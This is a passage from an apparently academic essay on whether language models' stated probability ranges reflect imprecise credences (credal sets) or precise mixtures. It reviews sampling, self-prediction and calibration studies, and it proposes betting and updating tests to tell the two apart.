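There is little evidence that the widths match. Yang and colleagues didn't compare their two kinds of range question by question. Fezzi's run-to-run spreads were usually much narrower than "30 to 60 percent", but Fezzi didn't collect any stated ranges.

A researcher can also choose among several spreads. The harbor's stated range has a standard deviation of 8.7 points, compared with 4.2 between runs, 8.8 between wordings and 9.7 in total. Someone who calculated all three and reported only the closest could claim an almost perfect match based on just three wordings. The lists in *Hearsay or Fact?* were two to four times as wide as the variation between repeated answers, so a stated range could not match both.

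To be convincing, a match would have to hold at temperature 1, across many questions with similar average estimates, and for a measure of spread that the researcher chose in advance. The researcher would also have to request each range several times.

### Can a model describe its own answers?

A stated range could also closely match the sampled spread because the model is predicting its own variation. It might estimate which numbers it would give if asked repeatedly, then report the lowest and highest. The two would then match even if the model had one precise credence and the spread were only noise around it.

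In *SelfReflect*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can describe the distribution of their own answers. They sampled 50 answers to each factual question and asked the same model to summarize everything it might answer and how likely each possibility was. To score the summary, they took another sampled answer and removed one word. A second model predicted the missing word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 answers. If the summary contains the same information as the answers, both predictions should give each candidate word the same probability. The score is the distance between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over many words and questions, so lower is better. It ranked a good summary above a nearly good one in 93 percent of pairs, and it agreed with human judges almost as well as they agreed with one another.

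For most of the 20 models, the summaries scored no better than the model's single most likely answer, and the few improvements were tiny. For Qwen2.5-72B, the most likely answer scored 0.091, a summary 0.094, and a summary after written reasoning 0.096. Models trained to reason did no better. Kirchhof and colleagues also trained a small model on 10,000 good summaries, which improved its scores on the training questions but not on new ones.

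They then classified Qwen2.5-72B's sampled answers and its summaries by whether they contained one possibility or several.

| | Summary gives one answer | Summary gives several |
|---|---|---|
| Samples agree | 18 percent of questions | 36 percent |
| Samples disagree | 7 percent | 39 percent |

The summaries listed several answers 85 percent of the time when the samples disagreed and 67 percent of the time when they agreed. The correlation between listing several answers and disagreement among the samples was about 0.2, so the summaries contained a little information about the model's own variation. If stated ranges worked the same way, wide ranges would be only slightly more common on questions where the model's estimates vary.

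Newer models may do better with ranges, because writing two limits is simpler than listing possible answers and the models tested date from 2024 and 2025. Qwen2.5-72B did well when Kirchhof and colleagues showed it 20 of its own samples. Its summaries scored 84, better than its most likely answer. A model that drafts several estimates in its reasoning before writing a range gets similar help, because it can read the drafts. Its range might match the spread of those drafts but not the spread of answers across new conversations.

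Newer models also seem to predict their own behavior poorly. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure, then measured how often they did. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behavior. Showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. Answers to a question about "capable AI agents in general" predicted a model's behavior just as well (0.28), and other models' answers about themselves predicted it better (0.35). Larger models were no better at identifying what was specific to themselves.

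Some evidence points the other way. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models trained to predict their own behavior predicted it better than other models with the same training did. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that a model could succeed at this by simulating its answer internally and reading off the relevant property. In the harbor example, the model would compute that "40" and "45" are the most likely numbers and write a range around them. The range would then describe the model's likely output and match the sampled spread under any of the five hypotheses.

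### Widths copied from human text

A model's stated range can also match its sampling spread without the model predicting how much its own answers will vary. If it learned from text to write wide ranges for wars, that text probably also contained more varied forecasts about wars, so the model's repeated estimates might vary more there too. Both widths would then reflect disagreement in the training data, and not necessarily the model's opinion about a particular war.

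Models have strong numerical habits. In one test, Dai and Wang asked for confidence on a scale from 3 to 38. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a number clearly outside the scale 18 percent of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so 9 percent of the time. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, Gemini reported exactly 100 for 68 percent of questions, although only 79 percent of those answers were correct. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 80 percent of uncertain cases when it rated its certainty with a number, compared with 14 percent when it used words. Even in the uncertain cases, most of its token probability was on the top rating. So a single sharp peak in the number-token distribution can come from habit and is not good evidence of a precise credence.

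These habits also depend on the request. According to *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), models trained to follow instructions almost never choose a multiple of ten below 100 when they pick a number from 1 to 100, while their untuned versions do not avoid these numbers. Yet models strongly favor round numbers when they report confidence. Because the preference reverses with the task, it looks more like a convention about what sort of number to write than a limit on the precision of the model's state.

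Habit can't explain everything about stated confidence, however. In Dai and Wang's study, the stated numbers separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.88. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model to state its confidence and concluded that the model had learned to use information from its written reasoning, not just to follow a format. A stated range could likewise combine a conventional width with some real information.

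Developers could also train a model to produce a match. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trains models so that the confidence they express agrees with a measure of their internal confidence. If the training target were the spread of sampled estimates, a successfully trained model would state ranges as wide as that spread. The match would be useful to someone reading the range, but it would be little evidence of whether the opinion behind it has an exact value.

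### Is there a single underlying state?

The argument from agreement assumes that different measures of confidence detect the same thing. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) tested three measures on the same written reasoning. The first used the token probabilities at each step. The second combined token probabilities with the model's internal activity. The third sampled ten continuations from the same point in the reasoning and counted how many were consistent with the original step.

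The measures disagreed substantially, even about which tasks the model was confident on. For the reasoning model QwQ-32B, the measure based on internal activity had its lowest average, 0.74, on a set of story-based reasoning problems. The sampling measure averaged 0.81 on the same problems, close to its highest average across the five sets. Because the measures use different scales, it is fairer to compare how they rank the sets than to compare their values.

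Disagreement among measures doesn't prove that there is no common state, just as a fever and a fast pulse can both come from one infection without being perfectly correlated. But it does make a common state a hypothesis that needs its own evidence. If a stated range matches one measure of spread while other measures of the same answers disagree, the match is weaker support for a common state.

### From one state to a credal set

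Even if a single state produces both the range and the spread, that state could be a precise mixture. If each run draws one value from the mixture, the estimates will spread as widely as the mixture's weights do.

The mixture has an advantage here because its weights imply how often each number should appear, while a credal set implies no frequencies until someone adds a rule for choosing its members. Levi's account would allow different numbers in different runs, but it doesn't require them to be equally common or to reach both ends of the range.

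A model that always reports the average of a mixture would produce no spread. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) classifies a system that averages over many possible networks as a credal set with only one member, because averaging leaves a single probability for each answer. A language model that answers "45 percent" ten times could also be reporting an average, so the absence of spread doesn't show that it has no mixture.

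### When frequencies ignore the probabilities

The mixture explains matching widths only if the model's sampled numbers follow its weights. Experiments with known correct frequencies give good reason to doubt that they do.

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, told models to answer "1" with probability $p$ and "0" with probability $1-p$, and sent each prompt 100 times. With $p$ at 45 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" only twice. The share of "1" answers stayed near zero when $p$ was just below 50 percent and jumped to nearly 100 percent just above it. All eight models behaved this way, and raising Gemini's temperature to the maximum of 2 made essentially no difference.

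When a prompt asked for two answers at once, the second often compensated for the first. With $p$ at 49 percent, the first answer was almost always "0" and the second almost always "1". With ten answers per call and $p$ at 15 percent, most models wrote exactly one "1" in the great majority of calls. Ten independent draws would contain exactly one "1" only 35 percent of the time, and would contain three or more 18 percent of the time. Several numbers from one answer can therefore have roughly the right average without resembling independent draws.

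The models failed in the same way when they had to work out the probability themselves. In a problem about assigning a fragment of genetic material to one of two genes, five models correctly reasoned that they should choose gene A 40 percent of the time, but then almost never chose it.

Newer models do the same. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, gave six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, target probabilities from 1 to 99 percent. When the two options had unequal probabilities and the models reasoned first, Haiku always chose the likelier one, and Luna chose the less likely one in only 6 of 960 replies. With a random-number tool, Haiku's average error fell from 16.8 to 2.1 percentage points and Luna's from 18.7 to 2.7, about the error expected from chance alone. The models could therefore use a stated probability correctly but couldn't make their own choices random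 in the right proportion.

Foster's results also show that pooling prompts can imitate a mixture. In one version of a game where the best strategy was to choose each action half the time, Gemma 4 chose the action listed first in all 1,440 replies. Foster had reversed the order in half of the prompts, so each action's overall share was exactly 50 percent, and someone who combined the answers without checking the order would have thought the model was choosing at random. Similarly, a researcher who pools estimates from many wordings of the harbor question may find a broad distribution even if the model always gives the same number for any one wording.

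Much of this behavior seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* measures the error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the target and observed shares, so that 0 is a perfect match. For the open model OLMo-2, the average error rose after every stage of this training, from 0.24 to 0.44. When the target was 70 percent "A" and 30 percent "B", GPT-4o answered "A" in all 200 calls, although it described the distribution correctly when asked. For some targets, the score of the top option exceeded that of the next by 14 or more. By the temperature formula, turning a gap of 14 into a 70/30 split would require a temperature of

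$$T = \frac{14}{\ln(0.7/0.3)} \approx 16.5$$

The highest setting available was 2.

The experiments show that sampled frequencies can be far from a probability given in the model's prompt or one that the model has just derived. The spread of a model's forecasts could therefore be narrower than its mixture, and further training could narrow the spread more without changing the mixture. The experiments don't show that models lack mixtures, because number-token distributions for forecasts are often much less concentrated than the ones in these experiments.

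### A wide range with stable estimates

The harbor example has this pattern. It fits a credal set plus a fixed rule for choosing a point, such as taking the middle. It also fits a mixture if the model reports the mixture's average, or if the draws concentrate on the most likely value, as in the coin experiments. Carr's agent, which has an exact credence but doubts whether it is the rational one, would give the same answers.

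A habitual hedge is another possible explanation, and asking for the range for the opposite event can help detect it. A model that gives "30 to 60 percent" both for reopening and for staying closed is probably using a stock phrase, since the second range should be about 40 to 70. But a model could pass this test by subtracting its first range from 100, so the two requests should be made in separate conversations and the test should cover many events.

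Stable estimates also don't mean the stated range is too wide. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared two ways of getting models to reproduce the distribution of people's answers in behavioral experiments. Most general-purpose models were more accurate when they described the distribution than when researchers sampled individual answers from them. If the same is true of a model's uncertainty about the harbor, its wide stated range would be a better guide to that uncertainty than the narrow spread of its sampled estimates.

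### A narrow range with scattered estimates

Suppose the model writes "40 to 45 percent", but its ten estimates run from 20 to 70 percent and most lie outside the stated range. Then the range can't be the credal set from which the model picked the estimates, or the bulk of a mixture from which it drew them.

One explanation for a mismatch is that the model has a credence near 42 percent, which the range describes well, and sampling scatters the individual estimates around it. In that case, the average of many estimates should fall inside the range, and the range should barely move when the researcher requests it again.

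The alternative explanation is restricted access, as in the window hypothesis. In that case, the stated range should change between runs. A researcher who requests the range only once can't distinguish these explanations.

Qwen2.5-72B's summaries showed this kind of mismatch on 7 percent of questions and the opposite kind on 36 percent. However, the prompts explicitly asked for all the possibilities, which encourages long lists. Models write overly narrow intervals for quantities, which suggests that other formats can reverse the pattern.

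### Equal widths in different places

A model could write "30 to 60 percent" and then give repeated estimates spread evenly from 65 to 95 percent. The width ratio would be 1, but no estimate would be inside the stated range.

A credal set can't explain this if the model's estimates come from its members. A mixture can't explain it by averaging either. Even if the stated range left out 10 percent of the weight and all of that weight were at 100 percent, the average could be at most

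$$0.9 \times 60 + 0.1 \times 100 = 64$$

The model probably answered a different question for each prompt. The range may reflect what analysts think while the point estimates are the model's own forecast, or the model may have used evidence in answering one prompt that it didn't use in answering the other. An agent can also have a credence outside the range of values it thinks might be rational, unless we assume the principle that Carr declines to rely on.

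The pattern across many questions would help explain the difference. If the point estimates were always about 30 points higher, the most likely cause would be a bias that one answer format adds to a shared estimate. If the difference were large on some questions and absent or reversed on others, there would be less reason to think that one state produced both estimates. Equal widths would not support the argument from agreement in either case.

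### Samples with two peaks

In the earlier example of a model that reasons first, the runs ended near 55 percent if they discussed the repair crews and near 35 percent if they discussed the weather. The standard deviation of these estimates is close to that of a uniform distribution from 30 to 60. But only 5 percent of the estimates would be between 40 and 50, compared with a third for the uniform distribution.

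Sampled estimates with two peaks could come from a precise mixture that puts a weight on each of two scenarios. They could also come from a credal set with only two members, unless the set has to be convex. Another possibility is that each run follows whichever argument comes up first, without weighing it against the other. The model would then have two partial assessments and no overall credence until a prompt made it combine them. A researcher could give the model both arguments in one prompt and see what estimate it gives.

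Two peaks can also come from an ambiguous question. If "reopen" includes small boats in some runs but not in others, defining the word should remove one of the peaks, even without new information about the repairs. If both peaks remain after the definition but disappear when the prompt includes the progress of the repairs, they reflect uncertainty about the harbor.

Estimates may jump between 0 and 100 percent, as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's did on cancer trials, simply because the model settles on yes or no while reasoning and then reports its confidence in that answer. If it settled on yes in 42 percent of runs, the estimates would average 42 percent, with a standard deviation of 49 points. That standard deviation would measure how often the model's answer changed between runs. Treating 0 and 100 percent as the limits of a credal set would imply total ignorance about the trial.

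### How far a match shifts the odds

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how weakly matching widths favor one kind of opinion over the other. Suppose that the widths match on a question with probability 0.7 if the model's runs pick different values from its set or mixture, and with probability 0.1 if the model always gives one representative value. Suppose also that a model with a credal set has a 40 percent chance of being the kind that picks different values, and a model with a mixture has a 50 percent chance. Then

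$$P(\text{match} \mid \text{set}) = 0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.34$$

$$P(\text{match} \mid \text{mixture}) = 0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.40$$

The table adds invented likelihoods for the other three hypotheses and starts with equal probabilities for all five.

| Hypothesis | Before the match | Probability of a match | After the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credal set | 20 percent | 0.34 | 31 percent |
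| Precise mixture | 20 percent | 0.40 | 36 percent |
| Precise credence, noisy output | 20 percent | 0.10 | 9 percent |
| No stable credence | 20 percent | 0.10 | 9 percent |
| Learned habit | 20 percent | 0.16 | 15 percent |

A match raises the combined probability of a credal set or a mixture from 40 to 67 percent. But it barely helps distinguish between the two, since the odds of a set against a mixture only move from 1 to 0.85 (0.34/0.40), slightly in favor of the mixture. A mismatch would move them to 1.1 (0.66/0.60), slightly in favor of the set.

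Testing more questions hardly changes this. If a model uses the same way of picking numbers throughout, the odds after $n$ matches in a row are

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7^n + 0.6 \times 0.1^n}{0.5 \times 0.7^n + 0.5 \times 0.1^n}$$

The odds are 0.81 after two matches and never fall below 0.8, because further matches only confirm that values differ between runs. Even if every model with a credal set picked different members between runs, the odds would be 1.75 after one match and could never exceed 2. To get odds above 2, a researcher would need independent evidence that models with mixtures rarely draw from those mixtures.

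## Tests that could separate a credal set from a precise mixture

Matching widths give little evidence for a credal set over a precise mixture, or the reverse, because both can cover the range from 0.30 to 0.60. The two differ in which bets they support, how they respond to evidence and what they imply about several events together. In the examples below, the credal set contains every probability from 0.30 to 0.60, and the "flat" mixture puts equal weight on the same values, so its average is 0.45.

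### Buying and selling prices

The earlier ticket pays one dollar if the harbor reopens. On Walley's account, an agent with a credal set buys or sells it only if the expected gain is positive under every probability in the set. An agent who has the flat mixture and cares only about average winnings buys below 45 cents and sells above it.

| Price | Credal set | Flat mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | Buys | Buys |
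| 40 cents | Does neither | Buys |
| 50 cents | Does neither | Sells |
| 65 cents | Sells | Sells |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an agent with an exact credence always finds at least one side of a bet acceptable, because the two sides' expected gains sum to zero. A model that declines both to buy and to sell a bet at 40 cents, and does the same at 50 cents, therefore seems to have a credal set.

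But risk aversion can produce the same gap. Take an agent with an exact credence of 0.45 who values a gain of $x$ dollars at $1 - e^{-1.35x}$, so that a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps. Its highest buying price $b$ and lowest selling price $s$ are

$$b = -\frac{\ln(0.55 + 0.45e^{-1.35})}{1.35} \approx 0.30, \qquad s = \frac{\ln(0.55 + 0.45e^{1.35})}{1.35} \approx 0.61$$

This risk-averse agent has a precise probability, yet its prices are almost the same as those of an agent with the credal set. Their prices differ more clearly when the stakes are smaller. If the ticket pays only ten cents, the risk-averse agent buys below 4.3 cents and sells above 4.7, while the agent with the credal set still buys only below 3 cents and sells only above 6.

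Attitudes to risk differ between models, so a researcher can't apply the same correction to all of them. In a gambling task in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), Gemini and one OpenAI model were more risk-averse than people, while Claude, DeepSeek and another OpenAI model were strongly risk-seeking. Risk-seeking raises buying prices and lowers selling prices, so it could hide the gap between them that a credal set would otherwise produce.

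A model may also decline both sides because declining sounds prudent. To check for this, a researcher can offer the same trades on a wheel with a known 45 percent chance of stopping on green, where even an agent with credal sets should have no gap. But finding no gap for the harbor wouldn't rule out a credal set, since the agent could trade at the midpoint of its range.

### A small bonus

If the prompt requires a model to choose between two tickets, its choice may hide the fact that it had no preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a way to distinguish indifference from an inability to compare, which is to add a small bonus to one option. An agent that considers the options equally good will take the one with the bonus, while an agent that can't compare them may remain undecided.

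One test offers the model a choice between the harbor ticket and a ticket that pays one dollar if the wheel stops on green. Under the flat mixture, both are worth 45 cents, so a one-cent bonus on either ticket makes it the better choice. Under the credal set, the harbor ticket is worth anywhere from 30 to 60 cents. A one-cent bonus raises the wheel ticket to 46 cents, but the harbor ticket is still worth more under some distributions in the set. Whichever ticket gets the bonus, it is worth more under every distribution only if the bonus is more than 15 cents.

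A model whose exact credence is 0.42 would also still choose the wheel after a one-cent bonus was added to the harbor ticket, because it values the wheel three cents more. The researcher therefore has to vary the wheel's chance until the model's choice switches, and add the bonus at that point.

Random variation in the choices is harder to deal with. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, models noisy choice by giving option $a$, with expected value $v_a$, the probability

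$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\alpha v_a}}{\sum_b e^{\alpha v_b}}$$

where $\alpha$ measures how closely the choices follow expected value. If $\alpha$ is 20 and values are in dollars, a model that considers the tickets equal takes the one with a one-cent bonus only 55 percent of the time, and the one with a ten-cent bonus 88 percent of the time. Such a model has exact credences but looks undecided. It would look equally undecided between two wheels with known chances, however, whereas a credal set should cause indecision only about the harbor.

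The order of the options can also affect a model's choice. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) tested 20 models on risky choices and found that conversational models were sensitive to order and framing, while reasoning models were not. Tests should therefore present each pair of tickets in both orders.

### Known and unknown chances

An agent with a credal set might always follow the cautious maximin rule, choosing the ticket whose lowest expected value is highest. This rule best matched models' answers in Yang and colleagues' comparison. In the bonus test, this agent behaves exactly like one with a precise credence of 0.30, because both switch to the harbor ticket when its bonus passes 15 cents.

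A ticket on the opposite event separates a credal set from a precise mixture. In one conversation, the agent chooses between the 45 percent wheel and a ticket on the harbor reopening. In another, it chooses between the wheel and a ticket on the harbor staying closed. The lowest values of the harbor tickets are 30 and 40 cents, both below the wheel's 45, so the cautious agent picks the wheel both times. An agent with an exact credence $c$ in reopening can't do this, because it picks the wheel over reopening only if $c$ is at most 0.45, and over staying closed only if $c$ is at least 0.55. This is Ellsberg's pattern applied to a one-time event. Risk aversion can't explain it, because every ticket pays one dollar or nothing, so the more probable one is better whatever the agent's attitude to risk.

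The test works even if a model's credence changes from run to run. In any one run, a model with a precise credence chooses the wheel over reopening only if $c$ is at most 0.45, and over staying closed only if $c$ is at least 0.55. Both can't be true in the same run, so the shares of runs in which it makes each choice can't add up to more than 100 percent. A total well above that would therefore count against a mixture. If each run drew its credence from the flat mixture, the shares would be 50 and 17 percent, a total of 67 percent, while the cautious agent's total is 200 percent.

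Suspicion could also raise the total. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a proposal by the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein that people avoid unknown chances because someone who offers a bet may have an advantage. If an agent with exact probabilities suspects this, it will avoid whichever harbor ticket it is offered. The prompt can reduce the suspicion by stating that a coin toss decided which ticket to offer.

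The existing experiments on language models use urns and are less decisive. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between an urn with a known 50 percent chance of winning and an urn with an unknown mix, with equal prizes. They describe the result as "near-complete ambiguity aversion". A model that gives the winning color in the unknown urn an exact probability of 0.49 should also pick the known urn every time.

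A consistent way of breaking ties could have the same effect. In the same study, the small reasoning model Qwen3 chose between sure amounts and gambles almost exactly by expected value, switching sharply where the two were equal. If it also assigns the urns equal value, even a slight bias toward stated numbers could decide nearly every choice. Adding a cent to the unknown urn's prize and making the other color win in half of the prompts would test both explanations.

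Tak and colleagues also found that emotion changed Qwen3's choices. A prompt describing sadness modestly increased its preference for the known urn, while adding a sadness signal to the model's internal activity reduced that preference, especially at high stakes. Sadness is not evidence about an urn's contents, so these choices don't depend only on the model's beliefs about those contents.

Larger test collections now include similar questions. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) has one based on Ellsberg's work. *Just Be Human* (2026), which uses cognitive biases to tell models from people, asks whether to try for a black ball from an urn with 80 white and 80 black balls or from one with 160 balls in an unknown mix. Only black wins, so here too a preference for the known urn is compatible with a precise credence, below one half, that a ball from the unknown urn would be black.

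Helzner used Ellsberg-style urns with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to measure how temperature affects $\alpha$. The method assumes exact probabilities, so it can't test for ambiguity aversion. Helzner notes that it also doesn't cover theories such as Levi's, in which two options may be incomparable. In Helzner's simulations, a realistic number of choices can reveal $\alpha$ quite accurately but barely separate an agent's beliefs from its values. Fitting credences to many bets therefore can't replace testing pairs of choices that no exact credence allows.

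### Learning from repeated trials

Credal sets and mixtures can also respond differently to evidence. Imagine a machine that shows a green light with the same unknown chance $\theta$ on every press, somewhere between 0.30 and 0.60. After $n$ green lights in a row, an agent with the flat mixture multiplies the weight on each $\theta$ by $\theta^n$, the probability of that run of greens. Its credence in another green is the new average:

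$$\frac{\int_{0.3}^{0.6}\theta^{n+1}\,d\theta}{\int_{0.3}^{0.6}\theta^{n}\,d\theta} = \frac{n+1}{n+2}\cdot\frac{0.6^{n+2}-0.3^{n+2}}{0.6^{n+1}-0.3^{n+1}}$$

This is 0.45 before any presses, 0.467 after one green and 0.550 after ten. With more greens in a row, it approaches 0.60.

In another kind of credal set, each member puts all its probability on one particular chance of green. The member for 0.30 gives $n$ greens a probability of $0.3^n$ and $n+1$ greens a probability of $0.3^{n+1}$. Its probability of green on the next press is the ratio of the second to the first, which is 0.30 however many greens there have been. The other members' probabilities also stay fixed, so the range remains 0.30 to 0.60. Making the set convex adds all the weighted averages of the members. Some of these averages change as greens accumulate, but the range doesn't, because the fixed members are still at both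 ends.

After ten greens, this looks like a serious fault. The member at 0.60 gave that result a probability 1,024 times as high as the member at 0.30 did, yet both keep their places. Philosophers call the problem belief inertia, and it is worst for an agent that begins in complete ignorance. Suppose its members give a hypothesis every probability $h$ from 0 to 1, and it sees evidence that is $k$ times as likely if the hypothesis is true. Each $h$ becomes

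$$\frac{kh}{kh + 1 - h}$$

This is still 0 when $h$ is 0 and 1 when $h$ is 1, and it takes every value in between, so the range is as wide as before, however strong the evidence.

The objection is most damaging to people who adopt credal sets out of respect for evidence. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, discusses the view that the set should include every probability function compatible with the evidence, which includes the stubborn ones. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes the resulting dilemma, in which the agent either stays stuck or excludes some members, apparently without evidence to justify doing so.

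This did not trouble Walley, who thought complete ignorance was a trivial state from which nobody should expect to learn much. He pointed out that learning can work well from sets slightly short of it. Suppose the set's members assign $\theta$ Beta distributions with means $m$ from 0.30 to 0.60 and parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that sum to 10. After ten greens, each mean becomes $(10m + 10)/20$, so the range becomes 0.65 to 0.80, half as wide as before. Another proposal in the Stanford Encyclopedia is to drop members that assigned the evidence a very low probability. If the cutoff were a tenth of the best member's probability, ten greens would shrink the machine's range to about 0.48 to 0.60.

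A range that moves with the evidence is thus compatible with either a credal set or a precise mixture. The middle 90 percent of the flat mixture runs from 0.32 to 0.59 before any presses and from 0.46 to 0.60 after ten greens. A range that stayed at 0.30 to 0.60 would count against the mixture, provided the model hadn't copied those limits from the prompt. The prompt's description of the machine should therefore suggest a range without stating one.

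### Predicting several outcomes together

A researcher can also ask about future presses without showing the model any results. For two greens in a row, the flat mixture gives

$$\int_{0.3}^{0.6}\frac{\theta^2}{0.3}\,d\theta = \frac{0.6^3 - 0.3^3}{0.9} = 0.21$$

An agent that is certain the chance is 0.45 gives $0.45^2 = 0.2025$, and the members of the set give values from $0.3^2 = 0.09$ to $0.6^2 = 0.36$. The flat mixture gives 0.21, which exceeds 0.2025 by the mixture's variance, 0.0075.

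| Prediction | Chance known to be 0.45 | Flat mixture | Set of fixed chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green on the next press | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.30 to 0.60 |
| Green on both of the next two | 0.2025 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.36 |
| Green on the next press, after ten greens | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.30 to 0.60 |
| At least 56 greens in the next 100 | About 0.02 | About 0.17 | About 0 to 0.82 |

Two presses are too few to test a model that mostly writes multiples of five, since it would round both 0.21 and 0.2025 to "20 percent". Asking about 100 presses works much better, because an uncertain chance makes extreme totals far more likely, and the difference is large enough to remain visible after rounding.

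Machine-learning researchers have turned predictions about pairs into a training method. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train a model on two independent answers to each question and let it see one while it predicts the other. Seeing the first answer helps only if the model doesn't already know the true probabilities. They measure the benefit as

$$V = p(y)\,\bigl(p(y \mid y) - p(y)\bigr)$$

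where $p(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$, and $p(y \mid y)$ is its probability once the model has seen $y$ as the first answer. With the flat mixture, one green raises the next prediction from 0.45 to 0.467, so $V$ is again 0.0075. Johnson and colleagues proved that if a model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, $V$ equals the average squared gap between its predictions and the true probabilities.

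The proof doesn't extend to ordinary language models, which have no such training. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) applies the method to predicting quantities and points out that most datasets have only one outcome per case, too few for this kind of training. A model without this training might raise its second prediction just because the first answer is in its context. It might also lower the prediction, as when Yang and Zhang's models made a second random answer compensate for the first. $V$ would then be negative, which is impossible for a variance.

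$V$ also assumes that each pair has one exact probability, so it can measure the width of a mixture but can't reveal a credal set. A model would have to state a range for the pair, such as 0.09 to 0.36, to reveal a credal set.

The harbor's reopening can't be repeated, so the nearest equivalent is a group of harbors that the same storm closed and the same crews must repair. If each has a 45 percent chance of reopening and all depend on the crews' speed, a model with a mixture over that speed should give the reopening of any two harbors a probability above 0.2025, the value if they were independent.

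### When learning widens a range

Evidence can even widen a credal set's range, an effect called dilation. A well-known case from the philosopher Roger White can be adapted to the harbor example. An official who knows whether the harbor will reopen paints over a fair coin, writes the true answer ("reopens" or "stays closed") on the heads side and the false one on the tails side, and tosses it. The coin lands with "reopens" facing up. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

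It landed heads if and only if the harbor will reopen. Consider a member of the credal set that gives reopening a probability of $x$. Before the toss, it gives "heads, with 'reopens' facing up" a probability of $0.5x$, and "tails, with 'reopens' facing up" a probability of $0.5(1-x)$. These add up to 0.5, so once "reopens" is visible, the probability of heads is

$$\frac{0.5x}{0.5x + 0.5(1-x)} = x$$

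The agent's probability for heads has gone from exactly 0.50 to a range of 0.30 to 0.60. If "stays closed" had come up, the range would have been 0.40 to 0.70. An agent with the flat mixture would move to exactly 0.45 in the first case and exactly 0.55 in the second.

White finds dilation absurd because the toss seems to reveal nothing about how a fair coin landed. In White's version, the agent knows nothing about the written claim, so its range for heads becomes 0 to 1 whichever side comes up. White appeals to the Reflection Principle, under which a rational agent should adopt now any opinion it knows it will rationally hold later. The agent should therefore have a range of 0 to 1 for heads even before the toss, although it knows the coin is fair.

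Joyce accepts dilation but denies that the agent ends up with the same opinion either way. Topey, in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, quotes Joyce's view that the two possible opinions about heads are "complementary". The members that assign heads the highest probability after one result assign it the lowest after the other. Each member's probability for heads is equally likely to move to $x$ or to $1-x$. These average 0.5, so no member violates the Reflection Principle. In the harbor example, the two ranges also differ.

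Topey replies that such differences don't normally matter. In Topey's example, Mark is 30 percent confident that Amanda came to his party and 70 percent confident about each of Becky and Carl. Tomorrow Jill will tell him either that Amanda came if and only if Becky did, or that Amanda came if and only if Carl did. Either way, he will become 50 percent confident that Amanda came, but whose presence he connects with hers will depend on what Jill says. Topey argues that Mark should move to 50 percent today, so differences in how beliefs are connected can't be enough to defend Joyce's view.

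A wider stated range alone doesn't show whether a model's answers fit a credal set or a precise mixture. Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar losses of opinion can be rational in a broader class of theories. A precise mixture can also produce a wider stated range, because once heads occurs if and only if the harbor reopens, the weights on possible probabilities of reopening also apply to heads. Prices again separate the two. At 40 cents, an agent with the flat mixture should buy a ticket on heads, while an agent with the credal set has no reason to buy or sell. A model that still answers "50 percent" for heads fits neither account unless it also gives reopening 50 percent.

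### Rewarding an honest range

A researcher might let a model choose between reporting a number and reporting a range if scoring could reward honest ranges, but Singh and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring can't. They call a score proper if an honest range does at least as well as any other report according to every member of the credal set, and strictly proper if it also does better according to at least one member. Any proper score for sets must be the same for every report, so none is strictly proper.

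Squared error shows why. People with exact credences of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60 expect penalties of 0.21, 0.2475 and 0.24 if they report honestly. If the report "0.30 to 0.60" carries one fixed penalty when the event happens and another when it doesn't, its expected penalty is a straight line in the probability of the event. For the range to do at least as well as an exact report at both 0.30 and 0.60, that line must be no higher than 0.21 and 0.24 at those points, so it is at most 0.225 at their midpoint, 0.45. Someone with an exact credence of 0.45 would therefore expect a lower penalty from reporting the range than the 0.2475 they expect from reporting honestly.

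Joyce holds both that accuracy makes credences rational and that they should be imprecise when evidence is thin. In *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) use an earlier impossibility theorem to argue that these two views are incompatible.

Singh and colleagues avoid the problem by involving the forecast's user, who applies a rule to turn a range into a decision, for example by weighting its two ends, and pays the forecaster a share of the resulting benefit. If the forecaster knows the rule, an honest range does at least as well as any other report, but another report may do equally well. Under equal weights, "0.30 to 0.60" and "0.45" lead to the same decision. The user therefore draws the weights at random after receiving the report, from a distribution that the forecaster knows and that leaves every weighting possible. The score is then strictly proper, as long as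 each exact probability has a single best action.

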